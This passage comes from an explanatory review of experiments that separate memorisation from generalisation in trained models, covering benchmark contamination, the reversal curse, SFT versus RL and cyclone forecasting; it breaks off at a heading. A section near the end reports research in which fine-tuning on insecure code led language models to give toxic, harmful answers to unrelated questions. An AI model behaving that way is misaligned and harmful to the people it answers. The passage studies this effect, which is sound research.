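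To find which test images benefited, Feldman and Zhang used the same subtraction to measure how much a particular training image raised accuracy on a particular test image. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image had a large effect. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and most of those 888 depended on a single training image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This drop accounted for almost all of the 2.5-point fall in accuracy on the whole test set.

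Feldman had earlier proposed an explanation. Rare cases make up much of the world, and a training set may contain only one example of each. Storing that example helps with the next case of the same kind. A training method cannot distinguish rare correct examples from mislabelled ones, so a method that benefits from storing rare correct examples will also store mislabelled ones. In the workbook, the teachers question has a memorisation value of 0.55, but a model that has stored it may still do better on a new question with reserved seats.

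Some of the benefit was contamination, since the strongest effects nearly always came from near-duplicate images or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and the image pairs behind them mostly showed similar things in unrelated photographs. Memorising an item can therefore help a model generalise, at least to items that closely resemble it and have the same answer.

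### A stored answer that misfires

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of what happens when a new item resembles a stored one but has a different answer. The team trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion adjustable numbers on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model and another that differed only in having some text inserted into its training data, including items from well-known tests.

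The researchers randomly chose how many times to insert each test item, from 0 to 256, so items with 256 copies were inherently no easier on average than items with none. They also removed 7,540 documents from the ordinary training text for matching something on the insertion list. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test item in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on items from three of the tests. Accuracy on the items kept out of training hardly improved, except for small gains on one test of factual questions and, with some scoring methods, on another test.

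WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has paired items with opposite answers. In an invented example, "The vase does not fit in the box because the ___ is too large" needs *vase*, and changing "large" to "small" makes the answer *box*. Wei and colleagues put only one item from any pair into the training data, with the correct word filled in, and then tested the models on the other item. This is a sensitivity test in which the tester knows exactly which items the model was trained on.

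The models did worse on the twins of inserted items than on unseen items. The researchers published the size of the difference only as a chart. Their standard 8-billion-parameter models got 66% and 72% of WinoGrande items right, depending on the amount of training. Guessing gives 50%, so the models had some ability to lose.

With only two options, a single wrong answer is poor evidence of memory, but the comparison with unseen items solves this problem. A model that was merely bad at reasoning about vases and boxes would do equally badly on both groups, and the twins are unlikely to have been harder, because the items were drawn at random. The insertions themselves must therefore have lowered the accuracy, probably because training on the first sentence makes "vase" more likely after "because the", and the twin begins with the same words.

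Another result complicates this explanation. They also inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions. When they tested inserted items in the other format, the models again did worse than on unseen items, even though the right answer had not changed. For items inserted as multiple choice and tested with a blank, accuracy fell further as the number of copies rose. Repeating a text can evidently disturb a model's handling of related text for reasons other than an outdated answer, and this may account for part of the loss on the twins. Under either explanation, the models had learned something about particular strings of words that did not help them follow the sentence.

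Wei and colleagues also used ELLie, a test of sentences with words left out. The standard models scored close to zero on it, while the models trained with inserted test items scored above 50%, even on ELLie items that had supposedly been held out. Many ELLie items share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, so the random draw had put near copies of the held-out items into training. The researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie to study the effect of the number of copies.

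In a further experiment, the training data included reworded versions of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models then did no better than chance on the original wording. This is limited evidence, because the models had little grasp of the subject matter to help them connect one wording with another. A Hubble model with 8 billion adjustable numbers and the same amount of training scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. When the same models trained on reworded biographies of invented people, they could often supply the facts in answer to a new prompt.

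### How many copies it takes

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated an earlier contamination experiment as one of ten experiments in a single training run. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. The model's accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on questions that appeared four times in the training text and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times.

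Combining ten experiments in one training run saves much computing, but the experiments may interact. Before the main run, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for interactions by training an existing model further on the different kinds of inserted text, and found them negligible. Wei and colleagues instead trained three small models, each with one kind of inserted text, and these matched the model trained with all the kinds.

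In another of the ten experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although none of them appeared word for word in its training text. A developer who searched that text for exact copies would have found none and might have wrongly concluded that the model had worked the passages out.

Most contamination experiments use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly with only a slight preference for the right option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied models that have to write out a solution. They put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, into the training data, and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the score, but at around 100 copies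 it jumped to nearly its maximum.

Length explains much of the contrast with multiple choice. If a model gives each token of a stored solution a probability of 0.99 and samples according to those probabilities, it reproduces 100 tokens without error 37% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. If it always takes the most probable token, it reproduces both perfectly. In the experiments, with 316 copies in training, switching from the most probable token to random sampling removed about 45% of the largest model's accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and practically all of it on solutions of 400. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest raising the randomness to expose memorised solutions. Random sampling also makes solutions that were not memorised less reliable, so a tester would need to know how much accuracy an uncontaminated model loses. In their models, random sampling roughly halved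 the score at low contamination and cut it by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination.

They also gave the contaminated models reworded and renumbered versions of the problems. Scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, even for models with 316 copies in training. They conclude that the gains were memorisation and not mathematical reasoning. The gains did not carry over to the changed problems, but the uncontaminated models also scored between 0% and 0.04%. The largest model had 344 million parameters, too few to do competition mathematics, so the result cannot show whether contamination would have helped or harmed a model with some mathematical ability.

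In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) put 50 items from each of five tests into training. They varied the pressure to memorise, rather than the number of copies, by changing how strongly the training objective rewarded confident predictions. From the lowest setting to the highest, accuracy on the included items rose by roughly 3 to 38 points, depending on the model and the test, while accuracy on held-out items stayed about the same.

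### New problems matched to an old test

Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial model without a particular test item. The nearest substitute is to write new items that cannot have been in its training data and compare its scores on the old and new ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the test whose problems GSM-Symbolic later rewrote with different numbers. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

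Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on them at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions of each kind and a model that solves 80%, chance could produce a gap of about 3 points in either direction. The largest drops are well outside that range, but the test can't rule out a small drop in the strongest models. The comparison is also less precise than a paired one, because the new problems are not edits of particular old ones.

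These comparisons assume that the old and new problems are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues took more care over this than most. They asked for new problems with the same numbers of steps as those in GSM8K, and discarded some so that the answers would be of similar size. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.

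These checks are reassuring but coarse. Two sets of problems can look alike and still differ in difficulty. With 14 people and a standard deviation of about one problem, the true difference in solving speed could have been nearly half a problem in the other direction. Two language models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but one was GPT-2, which can solve hardly any such problems and so had almost no room to do worse on the new ones.

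Comparing models with each other is a better way to check whether GSM1k is simply harder. If it were, models with similar GSM8K scores should have dropped by similar amounts. They did not, and some Anthropic models scored higher on GSM1k. A difference in difficulty could explain this only if it affected Phi and Mistral models in particular, perhaps because they had trained on narrower material. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test also tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, which is a further sign of memorisation.

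An easier new set can also hide contamination. Zhang and colleagues had a second group of people solve each draft problem and threw out those where the answers disagreed. This removed a third of the 2,108 drafts, probably including many of the confusing ones. If GSM1k is 2 points easier as a result, a model that scores the same on both sets has gained 2 points on the old one, and contamination may be the cause.

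The most contaminated models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Among Mistral's models, only the largest showed no drop, and the researchers doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even when the test is in its training text. The study dates from 2024, and the researchers promised to publish the GSM1k problems by June 2025 at the latest, so models trained since then may have seen them.

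### Before and after the cut-off

Another comparison uses existing tests, split by whether they were published before or after the model's cut-off, the date its training data ends. Tests published after that date cannot be in the training data. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Flanigan, which found that language models do better on datasets released before their cut-off than on those released after it. Runs N' Poses splits protein structures in the same way.

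Tests published at different times differ in more than whether a model could have trained on them. Researchers usually publish a new test because models have become too good at the old ones, so later tests tend to be harder, and their topics and wording change too. The same problem affected WikiMIA, a collection that labels Wikipedia articles as seen or unseen by their date. Methods for detecting training data seemed to work on it, but later analyses found that clues to the date alone were enough to separate the two groups. Hubble removed those clues by choosing at random which texts went into the training data. Standard detection methods could then barely distinguish MMLU items inserted once from items left out, scoring 0.52 to 0.58 on the largest model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For items inserted 256 times, they scored 0.99 or more.

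Using several models with different cut-offs would make the comparison much stronger. Suppose one model's training data ends in 2023 and another's in 2024, and both are tested on an annual mathematics contest. If the 2024 contest is harder than earlier ones, both models should do worse on it. If only the first model does worse, difficulty is a less likely reason, though the newer model may also be better at mathematics. Comparing their scores on the 2023 contest, which both could have seen in training, and the 2025 contest, which neither could have, would show how much better it is.

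### Questions found online

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as exposed if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They found that 13.8% were exposed. This figure is a rough guide to how much of a test is public, but a model may not have been trained on the pages found, and the search may have missed pages that were in its training data.

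They estimate that exposure raised scores by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the group of subjects. They calculated these figures rather than measuring them, multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of exposed questions and by 0.4. For science and mathematics, this gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054. The calculation would give a gain even if the models had memorised nothing.

To test for an effect on behaviour, Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions and gave the originals and the rewrites to six models. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on rewrites that described key things instead of naming them. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B each lost 14.6 points on the rewrites with descriptions, while GPT-4o lost nothing on those and gained 9 points on the paraphrases. Working out what a description refers to is an extra step, so a model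 that had never seen the originals could lose accuracy too.

The breakdown by subject doesn't quite fit these totals. It gives an average of 66.0% on the originals and a drop of 11.5 points, while the totals are 61.5% and 7.0 points. The figures should be close, because the subjects had about equal numbers of questions. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29% on the originals, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to read its answers.

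The main weakness is that the researchers rewrote different questions from the ones they had searched for. They argue that law and ethics lost the most and are among the most exposed subjects, but support this with search results for accounting and philosophy. The philosophy figure of 66.7% is six questions out of nine. It would be better to rewrite the 71 exposed questions and a similar number of unexposed ones from the same subjects. If rewording lowered scores more on the exposed questions, the difference would be evidence of memorisation, since any added difficulty should affect both groups.

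Reddy and Karmakar also hid a word in each question, or one of its wrong options, and asked the models to restore it. They counted 72.5% of questions as memorised on this basis. Their baseline for the missing word is the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary. Language models learn by predicting missing words from the surrounding text, so they would often succeed even on questions that were not in their training data. Running the same test on newly written questions would give a fair baseline.

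### Agreement, conflict and forgetting

The controlled experiments and GSM1k both show that contamination raises scores on the leaked items, sometimes by a lot, and that a contaminated model's score on new items is a better measure of its ability. The results seem to differ on whether a model that has memorised test items can also solve new ones. Phi-2 lost 6 points on new arithmetic problems but still solved most of them, while the models of Schaeffer and colleagues fell from near-perfect scores to almost zero when the problems changed. The models' size and training could explain the difference. Phi-2 had learned arithmetic from other material, and the MATH models were too small to have learned competition mathematics from anything. To find out which pattern holds for capable models, researchers could add MATH to the training data of a model that can solve half of it without having seen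 it. Hubble's largest models, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, are still small by commercial standards.

The evidence conflicts more sharply over small exposures. Reddy and Karmakar treat a question's being online as a reason to discount a score, but the controlled studies suggest that a few copies often have little effect by the end of training. Wei and colleagues trained six small models, inserting the text during only part of each run. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised it. In these runs, memorisation of passages with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted and then faded. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found substantial forgetting.

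Schaeffer and colleagues, on the other hand, report that a single copy had a clear effect. It did not improve the models' answers, but it made the correct solutions more probable than their projections allowed for any amount of uncontaminated training. This result calls for caution, partly because the projections extend a curve fitted to small models, but mainly because a single copy made up a relatively large share of the training text. Their largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so that share was about 70 times what it would be in Hubble's 500 billion. Both groups found that adding fresh text weakens the effect of a given number of copies. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which makes a single copy's share another 30 times smaller, though Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise from fewer copies.

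Placing test items late in training can undo the benefit of diluting them with other text. When Wei and colleagues confined the insertions to the last quarter of training, the model memorised more than when they spread the same text over the whole run. If a developer adds a collection of mathematics problems near the end of training and it includes a few test questions, the model has little time to forget those questions.

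## Changing one feature of the training material

Leaving a test item out of training shows whether a model's success depends on that item, but not what the model learned from the rest of its training. To find that out, researchers train two models that differ in only one feature of the data or training method, then test both on the same new cases.

One model is trained on a workbook of bus questions in which every bus has 40 seats, and a second model on a workbook in which the number of seats, *c*, varies. For *p* passengers, the rules ⌈*p*/40⌉ and ⌈*p*/*c*⌉ give the same answer to every question in the first workbook, so reducing the error on it cannot favour either rule. In the second workbook, the rule with a fixed 40 makes mistakes, and training corrects them. If only the first model fails a question about 53-seat buses, the constant 40 is the likely cause. A tester who had only that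 model could also attribute the failure to the difficulty of dividing by 53.

The comparison works only if the two workbooks match in length and difficulty. It also takes several models per workbook, since training involves chance.

### Facts learned in one order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) varied the order in which a sentence gives a fact. They *fine-tuned* GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on short statements about invented celebrities. In one group the name came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…"), and in another the description did ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is…"). Each group had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. They then gave the model descriptions and asked for the names, and gave it names and asked for the descriptions.

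| Order in training | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |

This experiment compares groups of facts within one model rather than comparing two models. The researchers assigned facts to the groups at random, so word order is the only systematic difference between the facts behind the 96.7% result and those behind the 0.0% result. The 50.0% result is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

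With only 30 facts, a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. But the model also failed in a larger version of the experiment, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Models of this kind can reverse a fact when the prompt contains it. They can therefore follow the reversed question, so the failure comes from what they learn when trained on a sentence.

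Swapping the two halves of a sentence is not always valid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. If Uriah Hawthorne is a composer, it doesn't follow that a given composer is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each fit only one person.

The best-known example in "The Reversal Curse" is weaker evidence. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent, it then named the child in 33% of those pairs, so the two percentages have different bases. Parents of celebrities are also usually less famous than their children. The researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained,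 and they call their conclusions from this test tentative.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each question set the right name against three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero. It always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. When the whole training set was in the prompt instead of being used for fine-tuning, the model was almost always right.

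Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure, such as a hierarchy of animals and their properties. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could infer these answers from other facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings", which links eagles to birds in the order the reversed question needs.

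Most explanations start from the training task. A standard language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that gives the name first trains it to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the weights needed for the reversed fact stay at zero. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that a deeper cause is that a model represents the same thing inconsistently when it reads about it and when it predicts it.

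*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tests the first explanation most directly. After standard training, Google's Gemma-3 4B, from 2025, still scored near zero on reversed facts. A version trained to reproduce each sentence after reading a copy with some parts hidden got 45.0% of the reversed celebrity facts right. Accuracy fell to 0% when the name was never hidden, so that training never required the model to produce a name from a description.

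Two remedies for the reversal curse work by adding reversed facts to the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Lampinen and colleagues have a model write out rephrasings and reversals of the training facts, then train on those too. Both methods greatly improve accuracy on reversed questions, but a model could pass after either by storing each fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of this in their own models, whose internal states for a fact and its reverse were about as different as those for unrelated facts.

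### A card game with another rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the training method instead of the data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these new values. With two queens and two twos, the old rule gives 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24. Under the new rule the same formula gives 28, and a correct answer is 12 + 12 + 2 − 2. A second task, finding a route through city streets, used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

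Both methods started from the same partly trained version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used the same amount of compute. The table shows accuracy under the changed rule. For navigation, accuracy is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
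| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Imitation lowered accuracy in all four tasks, and in navigation it removed almost all of the starting model's skill. The evidence for RL is weaker, at least in the card game, where it added 3 or 4 points and the model still failed 85% of the time.

Besides using reward instead of imitation, RL let the model revise its answer several times after feedback from a checking program. Chu and colleagues found that RL improved performance under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with one. RL also depended on earlier training by imitation. Without that training, this model's answers were too disorganised to score, and after too much of it, RL could not restore performance under the changed rule.

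The new rule also has a confound. Face cards count as 10 in training, so no number above 10 appears there, and the test changes both the rule and the range of numbers.

### Was imitation the cause?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the training prompts. If every prompt says that face cards count as 10, the model can ignore that sentence without making errors, just as a model trained on the first workbook can ignore the number of seats. To check whether the model was ignoring the rule, they stated a new one in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. They call this a fake environment. It works like counting old answers separately on a changed question.

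They also trained models on prompts with several different rules, such as counting all face cards as 8, or the jack as 7, the queen as 8 and the king as 9. Other models learned from worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Face cards = 10 | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | New rule stated, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
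| Answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 0% |

The first row supports their explanation, because the model retained nearly all its skill at the game but kept playing by the old rule. Varying the rules in training fixed this in the case where face cards counted as 5, so imitation does not always produce a model that ignores the prompt.

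However, varied prompts raised success to only 6% on the rule that Chu and colleagues used. The same model got only 4% of hands right when at least one card was between 14 and 19, so unfamiliar numbers probably explain much of the failure under the 11, 12, 13 rule. Worked reasoning closed that gap even with a single training rule, so fixed prompts cannot fully explain the failure in the card game.

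Fixed prompts mattered more in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The researchers changed the names of the moves, for example from "up" to "1". Llama scored 0% with numbered moves after training on answers with fixed names, and 91% after training with varied names. When it was trained on worked reasoning with fixed names, it scored only 43%.

Qwen2.5-7B fits the account less well. After training on answers that used one rule, it solved 61% of hands under that rule and 23% when face cards counted as 5. When the prompt stated a new rule, only 1% of its answers were right by the old one, so it did not do worse simply because it kept following the old rule. The published scores may also be somewhat high, since Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its average score on the same tests.

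The worked reasoning came from a model that had gone through RL on the task, with wrong answers removed. The result shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that a model would have learned it through imitation alone. The same qualification applies to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, in which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. They noticed that RL usually trains on eight answers to each question, while imitation trains on one. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on other subjects from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation of one answer per question raised it less. Imitation did as well as RL when it used as many answers as RL had produced, about 138,000. Imitating a mixture with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model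 did better than RL.

A further difference between the methods is which questions they learn from. A common form of RL has the model answer a question several times and weights answer *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, by

(*r*ᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average and the question has no effect on the model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that this automatic concentration on questions of medium difficulty explains most of RL's advantage. Chu and colleagues used an older form of RL with a different weighting, so the argument does not apply exactly to their experiment.

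The length of training matters too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B to imitate long solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model improved a lot at mathematics but little or not at all at other tasks. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on programming problems from 37.5% to 55.1%. Training on long worked solutions to a simple number game also raised both scores, to 53.0% and 43.8%. Weaker models seemed to copy the length of the solutions more than the method.

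These later studies on mathematics measure transfer to other subjects, not whether a model follows a changed rule, so they don't directly overturn the result of Chu and colleagues. Together, the replies greatly weaken the general claim that models trained by imitation memorise, but models trained to imitate short answers to uniform prompts do ignore a changed rule.

### Cyclones removed from the record

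In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on snapshots of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2015. They made five versions of the training set, trained five models on each, and tested all 25 on the 20 strongest tropical cyclones of 2018 to 2023. These storms were roughly Category 5, and their central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

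| Training set | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the snapshots removed at random, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Every snapshot with a strong tropical cyclone removed, also a quarter | Pressure barely falls below 980 |
| Strong cyclones removed in the Western Pacific only | Pressure well below 970 for many Pacific storms |
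| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | Pressure well below 970 for many Atlantic storms |

"Strong" here means a pressure below 988 hectopascals, or about Category 3 and above. The models trained without such storms forecast ordinary weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones as well as the others did, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

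As a control, the random removal took out as many snapshots, with the same spread over the seasons, and did no harm, so the amount of data cannot explain the failure. But each snapshot covers the whole globe, so removing a storm also removes the surrounding winds and temperatures in which it grew, and the random removal did not match those. The experiment therefore shows that the models needed the snapshots with strong cyclones, but it does not fully separate the effect of the storms from that of their surroundings.

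These models had still seen very low pressure, because the training set contained many deep storms from outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from a different source than tropical cyclones do, and their winds depend on pressure in a different way. Training on them did not help, whereas training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did, even though a model could in principle have tied what it learned to a location.

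The two kinds of removal also differ in size. Western Pacific storms account for about 51% of the cyclones removed worldwide and North Atlantic storms for about 9%, so the models trained without strong cyclones from one ocean still had many more strong cyclones in their training data than the models trained without any. To measure the effect of location separately, a researcher would need a model trained with the same number of strong cyclones removed, but spread over all oceans. This comparison would not affect the main finding, since a model trained without strong Pacific cyclones still forecast several of them.

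Successful forecasts did not mean that the model had the physics right. Around the centre of a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the pressure and the wind approximately satisfy

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *g* is gravity, *Z* the height of a surface of equal pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed around it and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the training set included strong cyclones. The complete training set improved the forecasts of intensity without making them noticeably more consistent with this law.

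Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet because each model took about a week to train on four powerful processors. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in the same way, but they have not tested this. Their test also addresses the question about unprecedented storms that the Pangu-Weather experiments left open.

Results look better in two evaluations of newer systems, but neither study removed strong cyclones from the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones and found that learned models in operational use improve on conventional cyclone forecasts in several respects. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that predicts intensity better than a specialised physics-based model. It was trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database, which is consistent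 with the finding that examples of strong storms matter. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* follows up the transfer between oceans by studying Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented in the region but may have had precedents elsewhere.

### Insecure code and the reason for it

In the experiments so far, the new cases resembled the training task, but Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found an effect on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned language models to answer requests for code with programs that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions.

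Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. A second control kept the flawed code but changed the request so that the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a security class. The harmful answers did not spread in this case either, so the flawed code alone cannot account for the effect.

The models may have generalised from what the exchange implies about the assistant. Giving someone flawed code without a warning is harmful, while giving a teacher the flawed example they asked for is helpful. But the control changes the wording of every training prompt as well as the implied purpose. A model could have learned to behave badly only when a prompt mentions a class, and ordinary test questions would not reveal that. A tester could check by adding the classroom wording to those questions. Another useful control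 would be a request of similar length that mentions a class but gives no reason for wanting insecure code.

The effect also varied between models, so the data alone does not determine it. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, both from 2024.

### Features that vary and features that stay constant

Training does not teach a model to respond to a feature that never changes. This explains why the Llama model kept playing by the old card rule, and why the one tested on Sokoban scored 0% when the moves had new names. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports results in robot control that fit the same pattern. RL did 42.6% better than imitation on unseen objects and tables, but the two were about equal when the look of the scene changed. The suggested reason is that training had already varied the scene at random for both methods, and neither method added robustness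 beyond what that variation provided.

Varying a feature in the training material doesn't guarantee that the model will learn what that feature does. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 20,000 invented facts. The training set presented 19,800 of these in both orders and the other 200 in only one. Word order therefore varied throughout the training set, and a model could have inferred that every fact can be reversed. With standard training, the models still scored near zero on the reversals of the 200. A model can fit such a training set just as well by storing each order as a separate fact as by learning to reverse facts.

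A model can sometimes transfer to a new value of a feature that was constant in training. Llama learned the card game from worked reasoning with face cards fixed at 10, and still solved 91% of hands when they counted as 5. Perhaps writing out the value of each card gives the model a step at which the rule in the prompt can affect the answer. The model had also learned to follow instructions before fine-tuning on the game, so it could generalise from more than the fine-tuning data.

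The range of values in the training material also matters. The varied card rules used values from 7 to 10, and the models trained on bare answers could then handle a face card worth 5, a number that had already appeared on the ordinary cards. They mostly failed with 11, 12 and 13. FourCastNet was trained on tropical cyclones of many strengths below the cut-off and did not extend the pattern to stronger ones. If a workbook had buses of 30 to 60 seats, a question about 53 seats would test whether the model uses the number at all, and a question about 90 seats would test whether it can apply the rule outside that range.

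## Changing one variable inside the model

One model might answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Another might have a stored link straight from Dallas to Austin, and similar links for every other well-known American city. If a tester changes Dallas to Oakland, both models correctly answer Sacramento, and more swaps of this kind would not tell them apart. A tester with access to the numbers inside the model can instead keep the question the same and change one of those numbers.

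### Copying a value from one run into another

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer computes new activations from these. *Activation patching* replaces an activation while the model is running. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that works like this for the capitals question:

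1. Choose two prompts that differ in one factor, here Dallas and Oakland.
2. Run the model on the Oakland question and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Dallas question, but at one layer and one word, replace the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and see how far the output has moved from Austin towards Sacramento.
5. Repeat for other layers and words.

If the output changes from Austin to Sacramento, the copied activation was enough to carry the difference between the two questions. If it stays Austin, either the relevant information was somewhere else, as *PatchLens* (2026) puts it, or a second copy of it survived.

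The choice of prompts determines which parts of the model a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that register the language. Parts that do the same thing in both runs don't show up.

The direction of copying also matters when components interact. Suppose the right answer needs both component A and component B. Copying A's value from a successful run into a failed one doesn't fix the answer, since B is still wrong, but copying A's value from the failed run into the successful one ruins it. If either component is enough alone, the first copy fixes the answer and the second does no harm. Copying good values into a failed run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, and copying bad values into a successful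 run tests whether it is necessary.

The layer matters just as much for the capitals question. Replacing the activation for "Dallas" with the one for "Oakland" at the start is nearly the same as typing "Oakland". Near the end, the copied activation may already contain the answer, Sacramento. Neither patch would show whether the model used the state as an intermediate step. Testing that requires changing only the model's representation of the state.

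### Replacing Texas with California

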